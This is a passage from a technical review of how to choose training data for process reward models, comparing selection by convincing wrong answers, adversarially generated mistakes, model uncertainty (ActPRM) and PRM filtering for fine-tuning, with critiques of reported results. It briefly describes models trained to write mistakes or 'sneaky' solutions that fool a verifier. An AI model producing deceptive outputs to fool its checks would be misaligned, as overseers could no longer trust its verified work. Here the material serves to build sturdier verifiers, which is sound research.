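No one appears to have repeated the comparison with human labels. The nearest independent test is by Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*. They worked with 565,000 solutions to problems with images, in which every step already had a hard label from 16 rollouts. They trained PRMs on three different quarters of the data and tested them against human step labels:

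| Quarter of the data | Steps labelled wrong | Average rollout success | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 3.6% | 0.86 | 3 |
| Lowest rollout success | 12.6% | 0.60 | 2 |
| Solutions with both right and wrong steps first | 11.0% | 0.72 | 1 |

Both selected sets beat the random one, so training on more mistakes helped. The set with the lowest success rates did worse than the mixed one despite having slightly more wrong steps. Li and colleagues attribute this to noisy labels in that set, where many steps counted as correct because of one or two lucky rollouts.

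Li and colleagues then scored every solution by how evenly it mixed right and wrong steps and by how reliable its positive labels were. Training on a tenth of the data, chosen by this score, matched training on all of it. This supports labelling solutions that contain a clear mistake after some sound steps, as most convincing wrong answers do. It doesn't show whether the mistake should also be one the current PRM misses, because they didn't use a PRM to choose. Wrong steps were also rare in their random data, whereas a small generator working on competition problems makes many mistakes anyway, so adding more wrong answers probably explains less of the gain in Lightman and colleagues' experiment.

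*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead selects solutions by the PRM's uncertainty. It compares this method with random selection, but not with selecting convincing wrong answers.

OmegaPRM's preference for failed rollouts from promising prefixes is the closest later use of the rule. Luo and colleagues cite convincing wrong answers as their inspiration, but they use the success rate of rollouts instead of the PRM's score, so the current PRM may already detect the mistakes they find. They didn't test this preference separately, so OmegaPRM's good results are weak evidence for it.

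In search engines and other retrieval systems, researchers call a wrong item with a high score a hard negative. *Beyond Recall Saturation* (2026), a study of legal search, reports that training on only the hardest negatives was unstable in preliminary tests, so its training sets also include medium and easy ones. This is consistent with reserving 20% of the places for other solutions. However, those solutions are also highly rated, so they add balance more than they add easy cases.

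Existing labels can also supply hard negatives. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) extracts about 26,000 pairs of right and wrong steps from PRM800K. It expands them to about 220,000 without new human labels by treating later steps from the same solution as wrong continuations of the current prefix. The PRM then has to learn whether a step belongs at that point, not only whether it is true. But some of these steps could be legitimate shortcuts. In the algebra problem, a solver could go straight from x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 to 5x = 6x − 14, and a PRM trained this way might learn to reject the jump.

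### Training a model to write convincing mistakes

Selection can only find mistakes that the generator happens to make. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a second model to produce convincing mistakes. This model rewrites a correct step from a MATH solution and earns 1 point if the new step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the PRM catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM earns 1 point for a correct judgment and loses 1 for an incorrect one. A program decides whether each rewritten step is wrong by comparing it with the original, so no person labels the steps.

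The mistakes became subtler during training. In a problem about rolling a die twice, the model at first miscounted the odd faces. Later it calculated the chance of success correctly for each of two cases, but weighted the two cases equally when one was twice as likely as the other.

Juneja and colleagues used the resulting PRM to guide four open models on five sets of mathematics problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest other PRM they tested, but averaging the scores in their table with equal weight for each test set gives a gain of about 2.3 points. On MATH-500, which is closest to the training data, their PRM did no better than the strongest other PRM with any of the four models. The gains came from the other test sets, which suggests the varied mistakes helped the PRM on unfamiliar problems.

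Juneja and colleagues' results may also explain the unstable retraining. They trained the PRM half on correct steps and half on mistakes from current and earlier versions of the model that generates the mistakes, so that the PRM wouldn't forget old kinds of error. They also added a term that keeps both models' outputs varied, and an optimiser designed for two models that learn against each other. In a test on three problem sets, removing the variety term lowered average accuracy from 85.2% to 80.9%, and removing the optimiser lowered it to 79.2%. Lightman and colleagues' selector may have needed similar safeguards, but its training was different enough that this is only a guess.

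The trained PRM still missed some mistakes, especially in solutions that used a theorem without checking its conditions. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the model that wrote the training mistakes rarely produced such errors. Real solutions from a strong generator could supply them, if the errors lead to wrong final answers.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trains a "sneaky" model to write convincing wrong solutions, and retrains the verifier over several rounds. The sneaky model needed more and more training steps to find wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. This is some of the best evidence that repeated training on convincing mistakes can make a verifier harder to fool. In a later version of the game, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) gives the sneaky model the correct answer, so that it doesn't have to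 solve the problem before writing a convincing wrong solution.

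## Choosing what to label: the model's uncertainty

A convincing wrong answer is worth labelling because the final-answer check shows that the PRM has made a mistake. Most active learning relies on the model's uncertainty instead. If a PRM scores a step at 0.55, the label will change the PRM noticeably whether the step is right or wrong. This approach needs no known answers, so it also works for proofs. But it can't find mistakes that the PRM confidently scores as correct.

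The training loss shows why both approaches make sense. If the PRM's scores are accurate, a step with score s has an expected loss of

expected loss = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s)

before anyone labels it. This is 0.69 at a score of 0.50, 0.20 at 0.95 and 0.06 at 0.99. With no other information, middling scores are therefore the best ones to check. A wrong final answer changes this. If the mistake is in a step that the PRM scored at 0.99, the loss is 4.6.

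### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, where some steps are ambiguous and would remain so after more training. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model having learned too little about similar steps. Duan and colleagues measure aleatoric uncertainty by how close a PRM's average score is to 0.5, and epistemic uncertainty by how much several scoring heads, or output layers, disagree. These measures only roughly separate the two, since an average near 0.5 can also result from too little training.

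The table gives invented scores from four heads. A step counts as uncertain if the mean of its scores is between 0.05 and 0.95 or their standard deviation is above 0.005. Duan and colleagues chose these thresholds.

| Step | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Which test catches it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The other cases are similar" | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | Mean |
| Use of an unfamiliar theorem | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.019 | Disagreement |
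| Wrong step that looks routine | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | Neither |

In the last row, the model is confident but wrong. The faulty line in the dog-walking solution, which subtracts 12x from only one side, may be an example. More heads would not necessarily help, because they share most of the network and learn from the same labels. Qiao and colleagues found that a PRM tended to overestimate a generator's chances of success when the generator was weaker than the one that produced the PRM's training rollouts. Heads trained on the same rollouts would probably share that bias.

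Disagreement also shrinks as scores approach 0 or 1. A head turns a raw output into a score with the sigmoid function, so for small differences

standard deviation of the scores ≈ mean × (1 − mean) × standard deviation of the raw outputs

If the raw outputs have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.025 at a mean score of 0.50 but only 0.001 at a mean of 0.99. The same disagreement in raw outputs therefore exceeds the threshold at a mean of 0.50 but not at 0.99.

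### How ActPRM selects solutions

Duan and colleagues' method, ActPRM, uses both tests. Its PRM starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and puts many heads on one shared language model, so a single pass over a solution gives every head's scores. The heads start from different random values, and a penalty keeps each one near its starting point so that they stay different:

training loss = average over the heads of [cross-entropy loss + λ × distance from the head's starting values]

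Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. When Duan and colleagues selected by disagreement alone, results improved with the number of heads up to about 32. Each batch of unlabelled solutions goes through five stages:

1. The PRM scores every step with every head, which gives a mean and a standard deviation for each step.
2. The first step with a mean below 0.5 is the first predicted error.
3. The method applies the two tests to every step up to and including that one, or to all the steps if there is no predicted error.
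4. If any of these steps is uncertain, the reasoning model QwQ-32B labels the solution up to its first mistake. Otherwise the method discards the solution.
5. The PRM trains on the newly labelled solutions only, and the updated PRM scores the next batch.

Suppose the PRM gives these invented scores to the flawed algebra solution from the first section, where the mistake is in step 5:

| Steps | Mean | Standard deviation | Result |
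| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 3 | 0.99 | 0.001 | Confident |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.012 | Uncertain, because the heads disagree |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.040 | Uncertain on both tests, and the first predicted error |
| 6 and 7 | 0.55 | 0.060 | Not checked |

One uncertain step is enough for the method to send the solution to QwQ-32B for labeling. If QwQ-32B labels it correctly, it marks steps 1 to 4 correct and step 5 wrong. If the PRM had instead been confident about steps 1 to 4 and had scored step 5 at 0.02, with all the heads in close agreement, the method would have discarded the solution. The PRM would already have identified the mistake, and its uncertainty about steps 6 and 7 wouldn't matter because the labels would stop at step 5. But the method would also discard the solution if every step scored 0.99, and then the PRM would never be trained to correct its error.

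The rule selects a solution if even one step is uncertain, so it selects long solutions more often than short ones. If each step has an independent 8% chance of being uncertain, the rule selects 28% of four-step solutions, 53% of nine-step ones and 78% of eighteen-step ones.

### What ActPRM achieved

Duan and colleagues first ran ActPRM on a pool of 100,000 solutions, each to a different NuminaMath problem. QwQ-32B had already labelled all of them, so the saving in this experiment was simulated. With half the labels, ActPRM scored 67.3 on ProcessBench, the same as training on all of them and 3.3% ahead of choosing the same number at random. After going through the whole pool, it had used 62.5% of the labels and scored 68.0. Using only one of the two tests gave worse results than using both.

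They then ran the trained PRM once over 1,061,763 new solutions from two Qwen generators and kept 563,030, or 53% (the paper's abstract says 60%). After further training on QwQ-32B's labels for these solutions, the PRM scored 75.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.5 for the Qwen team's 7B PRM. Both scored 65.5 on PRMBench.

These scores don't show how much selection contributed, because the problems and the judge were also good. A PRM with the same kind of heads scored 56.0 when Duan and colleagues trained it on PRM800K, so most of the improvement to 67.3 came from changing the data, before any selection. They attribute that improvement to the wider range of problems, but the source of the labels also changed.

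A control experiment by Duan and colleagues gives better evidence. They continued training the first-stage PRM on 256,000 solutions drawn at random from the selected ones and, in a separate run, on 256,000 drawn at random from the whole pool. Training on the selected solutions gave consistently better ProcessBench scores, although the paper shows this only as curves. About half of the solutions in the second run would also have passed the selection tests, so the difference between uncertain and confident solutions is probably larger than the curves suggest. They did not train on labels for the whole million, so it is unknown whether adding the discarded 47% would have raised the score further.

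The results have three weaknesses:

- **Thresholds:** Duan and colleagues compared twelve pairs of thresholds on ProcessBench, the same benchmark they report. Most of the results beat random selection at the same budget, so the advantage doesn't depend on one lucky choice, but the best scores are probably slightly too high.
- **Costs:** The paper says that ActPRM beat the Qwen team's PRM with 6% of its labelling cost. This is an estimate based on average token counts, and most of the saving comes from not using rollouts.
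- **Uses:** The tests measure only how well the PRM finds mistakes. Duan and colleagues did not try it in best-of-N or search.

The token estimate assumes that the Qwen team labelled 860,000 solutions, with eight rollouts per step and one judge's check per solution. This takes about 24,000 tokens per solution, compared with 1,900 for QwQ-32B's check alone. By this estimate, checking every solution in both of ActPRM's pools would have taken 11% of the tokens the Qwen team used, and selection reduced this to 6%. The Qwen team labelled 3 million solutions for its released PRM, so the true share may be lower. The estimate also leaves out the tokens used to write the candidate solutions, which came to about 0.66 billion for the larger pool, compared with 1.2 billion for ActPRM's labels.

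### The generator's uncertainty

The uncertainty can also come from the generator, assuming that a language model makes more mistakes where its uncertainty is higher. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, use this uncertainty to choose solutions and to decide which steps to check. For each of 3,500 MATH problems, they sampled 32 solutions from each of three generators. From each set of 32, they kept the two most uncertain solutions with right answers and the six most uncertain with wrong ones.

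They then treated every step as correct in solutions that reached the right answer. In each solution with a wrong answer, they found the step where uncertainty rose most from the previous step and sampled completions from there. If these did poorly compared with completions from the question alone, they labelled that step and all later ones wrong, and the earlier ones correct. Otherwise they tried the step with the next-largest rise.

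This took 40% fewer tokens than finding the first mistake by binary search. The table compares 7B PRMs trained on 40,000 examples each:

| Solutions chosen | Step marked as the mistake | ProcessBench F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most uncertain | First mistake, by binary search | 40.7 |
| Most uncertain | Most uncertain mistake | 40.3 |
| Least similar to one another | Most uncertain mistake | 36.7 |
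| Most uncertain | Random step | 23.5 |

The labels chosen by uncertainty took less compute and were almost as good as those from binary search. But Han and colleagues did not include a set of randomly chosen solutions, so the table can't show that choosing uncertain solutions is better than choosing at random. They report that their method usually needed to check only one or two steps, and take this as evidence that uncertainty locates errors. This is weak evidence because completions from almost any step after a mistake will mostly reach wrong answers. If the method picks one of those later steps, the real mistake is labeled "correct".

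The formula in the paper also doesn't measure what the text describes. It divides the probability of each token by the sum over all n tokens, and takes the entropy of the resulting shares:

uncertainty = −(z₁ log z₁ + … + zₙ log zₙ), where zᵢ = pᵢ / (p₁ + … + pₙ)

If every token has a probability of 1, the generator has no uncertainty, yet the formula gives its maximum, log n. A 400-token solution with no uncertainty scores 5.99, while no 200-token solution can score above 5.30. If the code follows the formula, the method mostly selects long solutions.

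*More Bang for the Buck* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the generator's entropy to decide where steps begin. Entropy at a token is high when several continuations are about equally likely. For instance, three equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.10, just above the paper's threshold of 1.0. Wherever entropy exceeds this threshold, the method follows the two most likely tokens, building a tree of solutions that it labels using the known final answers.

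A 72B PRM trained this way correctly judged whether a solution was right for 88.4% of ProcessBench's MATH solutions, compared with 87.8% for the Qwen team's PRM. This test did not require locating the first mistake. Cao and colleagues say they used 1.5% as much data as the Qwen team. That figure probably refers to the number of problems, since they used 7,500 and the Qwen team used about 500,000. Their 7,500 problems produced about 1.42 million training examples.

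### Combining scores with agreement between answers

Han and colleagues also use uncertainty to choose a final answer. Here it means disagreement among the sampled solutions, and the score of a solution is its lowest step score. They propose two rules:

- **Hybrid majority reward vote:** If one answer has at least half of the votes, return it. Otherwise, return the answer of the top-scored solution.
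- **Weighted reward-frequency vote:** For each answer, find the mean score of its solutions and its number of votes. Rescale both to run from 0 to 1 across the answers, and return the answer with the highest average of the two.

Take the six solutions from the earlier example of weighted voting, where the right answer is 14:

| Answer | Votes | Mean score | Rescaled votes | Rescaled score | Average |
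| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 3 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

The hybrid rule returns 7, because it has exactly half of the votes. The weighted rule returns 14.

In tests with up to 128 solutions per problem, both rules beat majority voting and best-of-N with each of three PRMs, and the weighted rule was usually more reliable. On MATH-500, the generator was right every time on more than half of the problems and never right on about 100, so a voting rule could change the result on fewer than 150. Han and colleagues did not compare their rules with ordinary score-weighted voting, which also returns 14 in this example.

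### Choosing among existing labels

If rollouts have already labelled every step, selection can still reduce the cost of training. Li and colleagues explain why this works with a simplified model of a PRM for problems with images. Suppose an ideal PRM gives a step the probability q of being correct. The average squared size of the training update from that step is then proportional to q(1 − q), which is largest at q = 0.5. If a share η of the labels is wrong, this becomes

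(1 − 4η) × q(1 − q) + η

At q = 0.5 with 10% wrong labels, the total is 0.25, of which 0.15 depends on the step and 0.10 is noise. Uncertain steps are therefore useful only if their labels are reliable. Li and colleagues turn this into a score for each solution:

score = [p(1 − p) + 0.05] × R

Here p is the share of steps labelled correct, and R is the average success rate of rollouts from those steps. A seven-step solution with four steps labelled correct and an R of 0.75 scores 0.22. If only two of 16 rollouts from each of those four steps had succeeded, R would be 0.125 and the score would be 0.04, lower than the 0.05 for a flawless solution whose rollouts all succeed.

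A solution can have a high p(1 − p) even if no single step is uncertain, for example when four steps are obviously correct and three are obviously wrong. Li and colleagues prove only that, apart from random variation, p(1 − p) is an upper limit on the average uncertainty of the steps.

The table shows F1 on VisualProcessBench, a set of human step labels for problems with images, using two base models:

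| Share of the data | InternVL, random | InternVL, selected | Qwen, random | Qwen, selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 63.3 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 64.4 |
| 10% | 62.9 | 65.5 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| 25% | 63.4 | 65.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| 100% | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 65.6 |

InternVL needed a tenth of the data to match its score with the full set, and Qwen needed about a quarter. Random subsets also did well once they were large enough, so a lot of the data was redundant. Small differences may be noise, since Qwen scored 59.8 with a random 15% of the data, lower than with a random 10%.

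Most of the gain comes from selecting for a mixture of correct and wrong steps. With InternVL and a quarter of the data, selecting by mixture alone gave 64.7, while selecting by R alone gave 62.8, which was slightly worse than random selection.

This study also tested the PRMs in best-of-16 selection on four sets of problems. Average accuracy was 38.4% with the PRM trained on the selected quarter of the data, 37.1% with a random quarter and 37.0% with all the data. The gain is small, but it shows that selecting training data can improve the choice of solutions as well as the detection of mistakes.

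### When uncertainty does not help

Selecting data by uncertainty has had mixed results outside PRMs. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) used disagreement among several reward models to choose which pairs of summaries people should compare, but found no significant improvement on real human data. On artificial data, disagreement predicted errors only moderately well, although it got better with more models. *RewardUQ* (2026) suggests that results in this field have been weak partly because most earlier work started from general language models. Its experiments indicate that models already tuned for judging responses would have been a better starting point. ActPRM's second stage had this advantage because it used a trained PRM to make the selection.

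Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, compared uncertain cases with known mistakes, although the labels were final answers for reinforcement learning. They obtained the true answers to 20% of the problems and used the generator's majority answer for the rest. One method chose the problems on which the sampled answers varied most. Another, the oracle, chose those where replacing the majority answer with the true one would change the training signal most. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics test sets:

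| Generator | Random | Most varied answers | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 22.9% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 32.2% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.5% | 36.9% | 39.5% |

For the two larger generators, correcting the most misleading answers helped much more than labelling uncertain problems. This oracle can't be used in that setting because it requires the true answers before choosing which ones to obtain. In PRM labelling, the final answers are often known and the step labels are harder to obtain, so a similar rule is practical. The comparison may still overstate the rule's benefit for PRMs, because the oracle also removes the most harmful wrong answers from training, whereas a solution that nobody selects for a PRM is simply left out. A better measure of uncertainty might also change the result. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) reports that its measure makes answer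 labelling for reinforcement learning more efficient.

### Comparing the selection rules

| Rule | Known answers needed? | Work before selection | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing wrong answers | Yes | Generate solutions, check answers, score with a PRM | About 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection in best-of-500; a large PRM supplied the labels |
| ActPRM | No | Generate solutions, score with a many-headed PRM | Same ProcessBench score with half the labels, and a larger random control; no test of selecting solutions |
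| Han and colleagues | Yes | Generate solutions, record token probabilities, check answers | Better than choosing dissimilar solutions; no random control |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, for the rollouts | Label every step with rollouts | Full-data score with 10% to 25% of the data, and gains in best-of-16 |

The savings in the last column aren't comparable, because the studies used different labels, budgets and tests. Li and colleagues' rule doesn't reduce labelling, because it can be applied only after everything is labelled. ActPRM wasn't very selective, keeping about half of its pool, while Lightman and colleagues' experiment could select as few as ten solutions from 1,000. With a budget that small, ActPRM would have to rank the uncertain solutions, which Duan and colleagues did not test.

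ActPRM and the rule for convincing wrong answers also select many of the same solutions. If a five-step solution has a wrong final answer and the product of its mean step scores is between 0.05 and 0.77, at least one step that ActPRM checks must score between 0.05 and 0.95, so ActPRM would select the solution too. If the product is below 0.05, ActPRM can miss the solution only when the PRM has scored a step below 0.05, so the solution isn't convincing. ActPRM can also miss solutions with a product above 0.77. Best-of-N is most likely to return those, so missing confident errors is a more serious problem for a PRM meant for search than ActPRM's ProcessBench score suggests.

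A PRM may also be uncertain about steps that don't matter to the search. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) raises this problem for navigation tasks, where a model can be unsure about places that no good route passes through. Its method labels uncertain places only if they lie on a path towards promising ones. The equivalent for a PRM would be to label uncertain steps only in solutions that rank high enough for the search to keep.

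These rules can save labels only by examining more unlabelled solutions. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) proves this for a simplified family of 2^m possible verifiers. Choosing what to label can identify the right verifier with m expert judgements, but the pool must grow in proportion to 2^m. With m = 20, this requires 20 labels and a pool on the order of a million partial solutions. Examining more solutions to save labels is worthwhile when people do the labelling, but much less clearly so when a language model does.

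If the answers are known and the PRM will guide a search, it is better to start by labelling convincing wrong answers, because they include errors that selecting by uncertainty misses. Selecting by uncertainty is more useful for proofs and for solutions with right answers, which the first method leaves out. A labelling budget could be split between the two methods, but none of these studies tested that.

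## Choosing which solutions to train the generator on

A PRM can also be used to select the example solutions for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the generator, or a smaller student model, to make those solutions more probable. The selection uses the PRM's current scores, and no labels are added at this stage.

The solutions most useful for labelling differ from those the generator should imitate. In the earlier table of six solutions to the algebra problem, solution B was the best one to label because the PRM scored it 0.88 although its answer was wrong. The generator should imitate solution A, which scored 0.93 and had the right answer. Solution E also had the right answer but scored only 0.40, so a filter on PRM scores would drop it. That is the right decision if E's reasoning is flawed, but it loses a good training example if the PRM has underrated E.

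The usual method, rejection sampling fine-tuning, doesn't use a PRM. Researchers sample many solutions and train the generator on those with right answers. Some of these solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Suppose 20% are flawed, and a PRM rejects 60% of the flawed solutions and 5% of the sound ones. The flawed share of the training set falls from 20% to 9.5%. On easy problems, where perhaps 4% are flawed, the same PRM would lower the share only to 1.7%. Filtering by step score could therefore help most on hard problems, but PRMs are also least accurate there.

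### Filtering, ranking and pairing

The simplest method sets a minimum score. *ClawTrack* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, includes a filter that keeps an agent's run for training only if the outcome is correct and the average process score is at least 0.65. A language model scores each turn:

score of a turn = goal alignment × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × use of information + 0.2 × checking of results)

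One run earned a perfect task score, but its process score was 0.38 because the agent made irrelevant searches from turn 5 to turn 12 before it found the answer by chance. The process filter drops this run, which an outcome filter would keep.

For each problem, ranking keeps the few highest-scoring solutions that reach the right answer, even if their scores are low. This retains hard problems, most of which a fixed threshold would remove, but it also lets in some doubtful solutions.

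Pairing also uses the low-scored solutions. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Learning to Reason via Self-Iterative Process Feedback for Small Language Models*, pair two solutions to the same problem if their average step scores differ by at least a set margin. The generator then learns to prefer the higher-scored one. The training loss, called ORPO, has two parts:

loss = −log P(chosen) − β log σ(log [odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)]), where odds = P / (1 − P)

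The first term trains the generator to imitate the chosen solution, and the second widens the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected solutions. The imitation term matters because the gap can widen even while the chosen solution becomes less probable. DPO, an older method, rewards only the gap, and the chosen solutions did become less probable under it here. Even with PRM scores, DPO left a 2B Gemma model less accurate on GSM8K (28.4%) than fine-tuning on the original data did (31.5%).

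The table compares selection by final answer with selection by PRM score. MBPP is a set of short programming tasks.

| Training data | Gemma 2B, GSM8K | TinyLlama, GSM8K | Phi-1.5, MBPP | Gemma 2B, MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original solutions | 31.5% | 13.8% | 35.2% | 29.8% |
| Sampled solutions, final answers | 34.8% | 14.4% | 34.6% | 27.5% |
| Sampled solutions, PRM scores | 34.6% | 14.6% | 36.6% | 28.6% |
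| Pairs, final answers | 37.9% | 14.3% | 28.5% | 31.5% |
| Pairs, PRM scores, one round | 38.2% | 16.2% | 36.9% | 31.8% |
| Pairs, PRM scores, three rounds | 44.0% | 18.6% | 37.1% | 33.7% |

After one round of training, the PRM's scores made little difference in most cases. The one large gain, for Phi-1.5, may come from the loss function, because the method that paired solutions by final answers used a different one. The results over repeated rounds are better evidence that step scores help. When Chen and colleagues ran their method on GSM8K with final answers alone, accuracy eventually declined, but with PRM scores it kept improving. However, the PRM was built on a 7B mathematics model, so the small generators were also learning from a stronger model's scores.

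### Training data from search

Step scores can also shape the solutions before anyone filters them. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, generate training solutions by Monte Carlo tree search. Their PRM predicts a value for each prefix that combines correctness with how much of the solution remains:

new value = old value ± (1 − old value) / (steps still needed + 1)

The sign is plus for a correct step and minus for a wrong one, and the value never falls below 0. In a seven-step solution, each correct step adds 1/7, so the algebra example stands at 0.57 after four steps. A correct fifth step would raise the value to 0.71, but the mistaken one lowers it to 0.46 because three steps are still needed. The training labels count a step as correct if some path from it in the search tree reaches the right answer.

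After the search, the generator trains on solutions selected by checking their final answers. The PRM also trains on the new data, and the cycle repeats. The main comparison was with ReST-EM, which samples solutions without search and keeps those with correct answers. Scores are averaged over MATH, GPQA Diamond and a set of hard Chinese exam questions, and the trained models' scores are from after two rounds.

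| Generator | MATH: start | MATH: ReST-EM | MATH: ReST-MCTS | Average: start | Average: ReST-EM | Average: ReST-MCTS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.8% | 33.5% | 34.3% | 24.8% | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 29.3% | 23.9% | 24.4% | 22.3% | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| SciGLM 6B | 25.2% | 25.9% | 23.9% | 33.6% | 33.3% | 35.9% |

ReST-MCTS had the better average with every generator, but the advantage came mostly from the two smaller tests. On MATH, which resembles most of the training problems, it was slightly ahead with two generators and behind with one. Mistral, which had already been fine-tuned on mathematics, got worse on MATH with either method. After training, Llama's average only matched the untrained model's average with a few worked examples in its prompt. These results weakly support the idea that search guided by a PRM produces better training data.

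In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a much larger gain. They collected 747,000 mathematics problems and ran four rounds of tree search and training. The generator writes each step as text with Python code, and the search discards any step whose code fails to run. In the first two rounds, each step's value is the average result of the paths through it, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as −1. If eight of the ten paths through a step end correctly, its value is 0.6. From the third round, a PRM supplies each step's starting value, and the results of the paths then adjust it.

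For each problem, the generator trains on the two right-answer solutions with the highest average step value. This favours approaches that the generator usually completes, so it may pass over an unusual but sound solution. Guan and colleagues trained the same 7B Qwen model on this set and on two alternatives, each with two right-answer solutions per problem:

| Solutions | MATH | AIME 2024 | Olympiad Bench | GSM8K |
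| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen at random | 72.4% | 10.0% | 41.0% | 87.5% |
| Ranked highest by an ORM, from 32 samples | 73.4% | 13.3% | 44.7% | 89.3% |
| From search, ranked by step value | 78.4% | 26.7% | 47.1% | 89.7% |

The last two rows differ too much on MATH to dismiss, but ranking by step value may explain only part of the difference. The search allowed up to 128 attempts at the hardest problems and eventually solved 81% of the Olympiad-level ones, so its training set probably contained more hard problems. Training on right-answer solutions drawn at random from the same search trees would show what the ranking added, but the comparison doesn't include this test.

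### Choosing long reasoning traces for a student

Developers often train small models on the output of a large reasoning model, which consists of a long thinking trace followed by a tidy final response. In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether PRMs can choose the best outputs for training. They started with 59,000 traces from a Gemini reasoning model, selected the 1,000 with the highest average step score under each PRM, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on each selection. They compared these selections with s1k, a set of 1,000 examples that people helped to choose.

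| How the 1,000 traces were chosen | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 16.7% | 20.0% | 68.4% | 34.8% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 67.8% | 33.3% |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 13.3% | 13.3% | 71.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | 26.7% | 20.0% | 73.2% | 39.4% |
| Qwen PRM, 72B | 33.3% | 26.7% | 77.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen PRM, 72B, final responses only | 36.7% | 26.7% | 77.8% | 40.9% |
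| People (s1k) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 78.8% | 41.4% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM, 7B | 40.0% | 33.3% | 84.8% | 47.5% |

Selecting solutions with Math-Shepherd's PRM did worse than random selection on all four tests. Zou and colleagues attribute the weak results to a mismatch between thinking traces and the PRMs' training data. Thinking traces include abandoned ideas and returns to earlier steps, while the older PRMs were trained on orderly solutions. The 72B PRM did slightly better when it scored only the final responses, which fits this explanation.

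ReasonFlux-PRM learns from scored thinking traces. Each step's training score combines its similarity to the final response, its coherence with the previous step and GPT-4o's judgement of its logic. A separate score for the whole trace tests its strategy. A language model summarises the strategy as a template, another model tries to solve the problem by following the template, and the score is its success rate. The selection rule is

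score of a trace = average step score + α × whole-trace score

The whole-trace score seems to matter a great deal. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell to 6.7% when the score's weight, α, was only 0.1. It makes sense that a strategy another model can follow would be good training material for a student, but testing for that goes well beyond checking steps.

The lead over the human-chosen set is 30 problems on MATH-500, 12 questions on GPQA Diamond and only two problems on AIME 2024. In the paper's own test of α, no single value matched all the headline results. One value gave 40.0% on AIME 2024 but 83.6% on MATH-500, and another gave 84.8% on MATH-500 but 33.3% on AIME 2024. Still, every value tested gave a higher MATH-500 score than the human-chosen set.

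### Using solutions that failed

Wrong solutions can be useful training examples, although these selection methods assume otherwise. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that training on model-written solutions with wrong final answers can improve reasoning, and can work better than training on human-written solutions. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared 1,000 reasoning traces with the 421 of them that had right answers, and favours the full set. Filtering mostly removed long, exploratory traces on hard problems, but it also removed more than half of the data, so the lost variety may not fully explain the result.

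Step scores make it possible to train on the good parts of a failed solution. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) scores each segment by its progress, because filtering by outcome alone discards useful work. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version on software agents. Claude Sonnet 4 marked the harmful steps in 5,000 failed runs. The student, a 32B Qwen coding model, read those steps as context but was not trained to produce them. In the algebra example, a student trained this way would learn to produce steps 1 to 4 but not step 5.

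The table shows the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, averaged over seven evaluation runs.

| Training data | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9% |
| Successful and failed runs, all steps | 28.5% |
| Successful and failed runs, harmful steps masked in the failed ones | 32.2% |
| Successful and failed runs, harmful steps masked in both | 29.4% |

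Masking steps in the failed runs turned harmful data into slightly useful data. The gain over training on successful runs alone was 1.3 points, little more than the 1.1-point average difference that Slinko and colleagues found between training runs with different random seeds. Coverage over seven attempts was 45.8% in both cases.

Masking steps in the successful runs as well produced a worse student than training on those runs unfiltered. The judge's errors are a likely reason. On 444 hand-labelled steps, it flagged only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. A successful outcome is already good evidence that a run's steps were sound, so a judge this weak can easily mask more good steps than bad ones.

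### When the generator learns the PRM's errors

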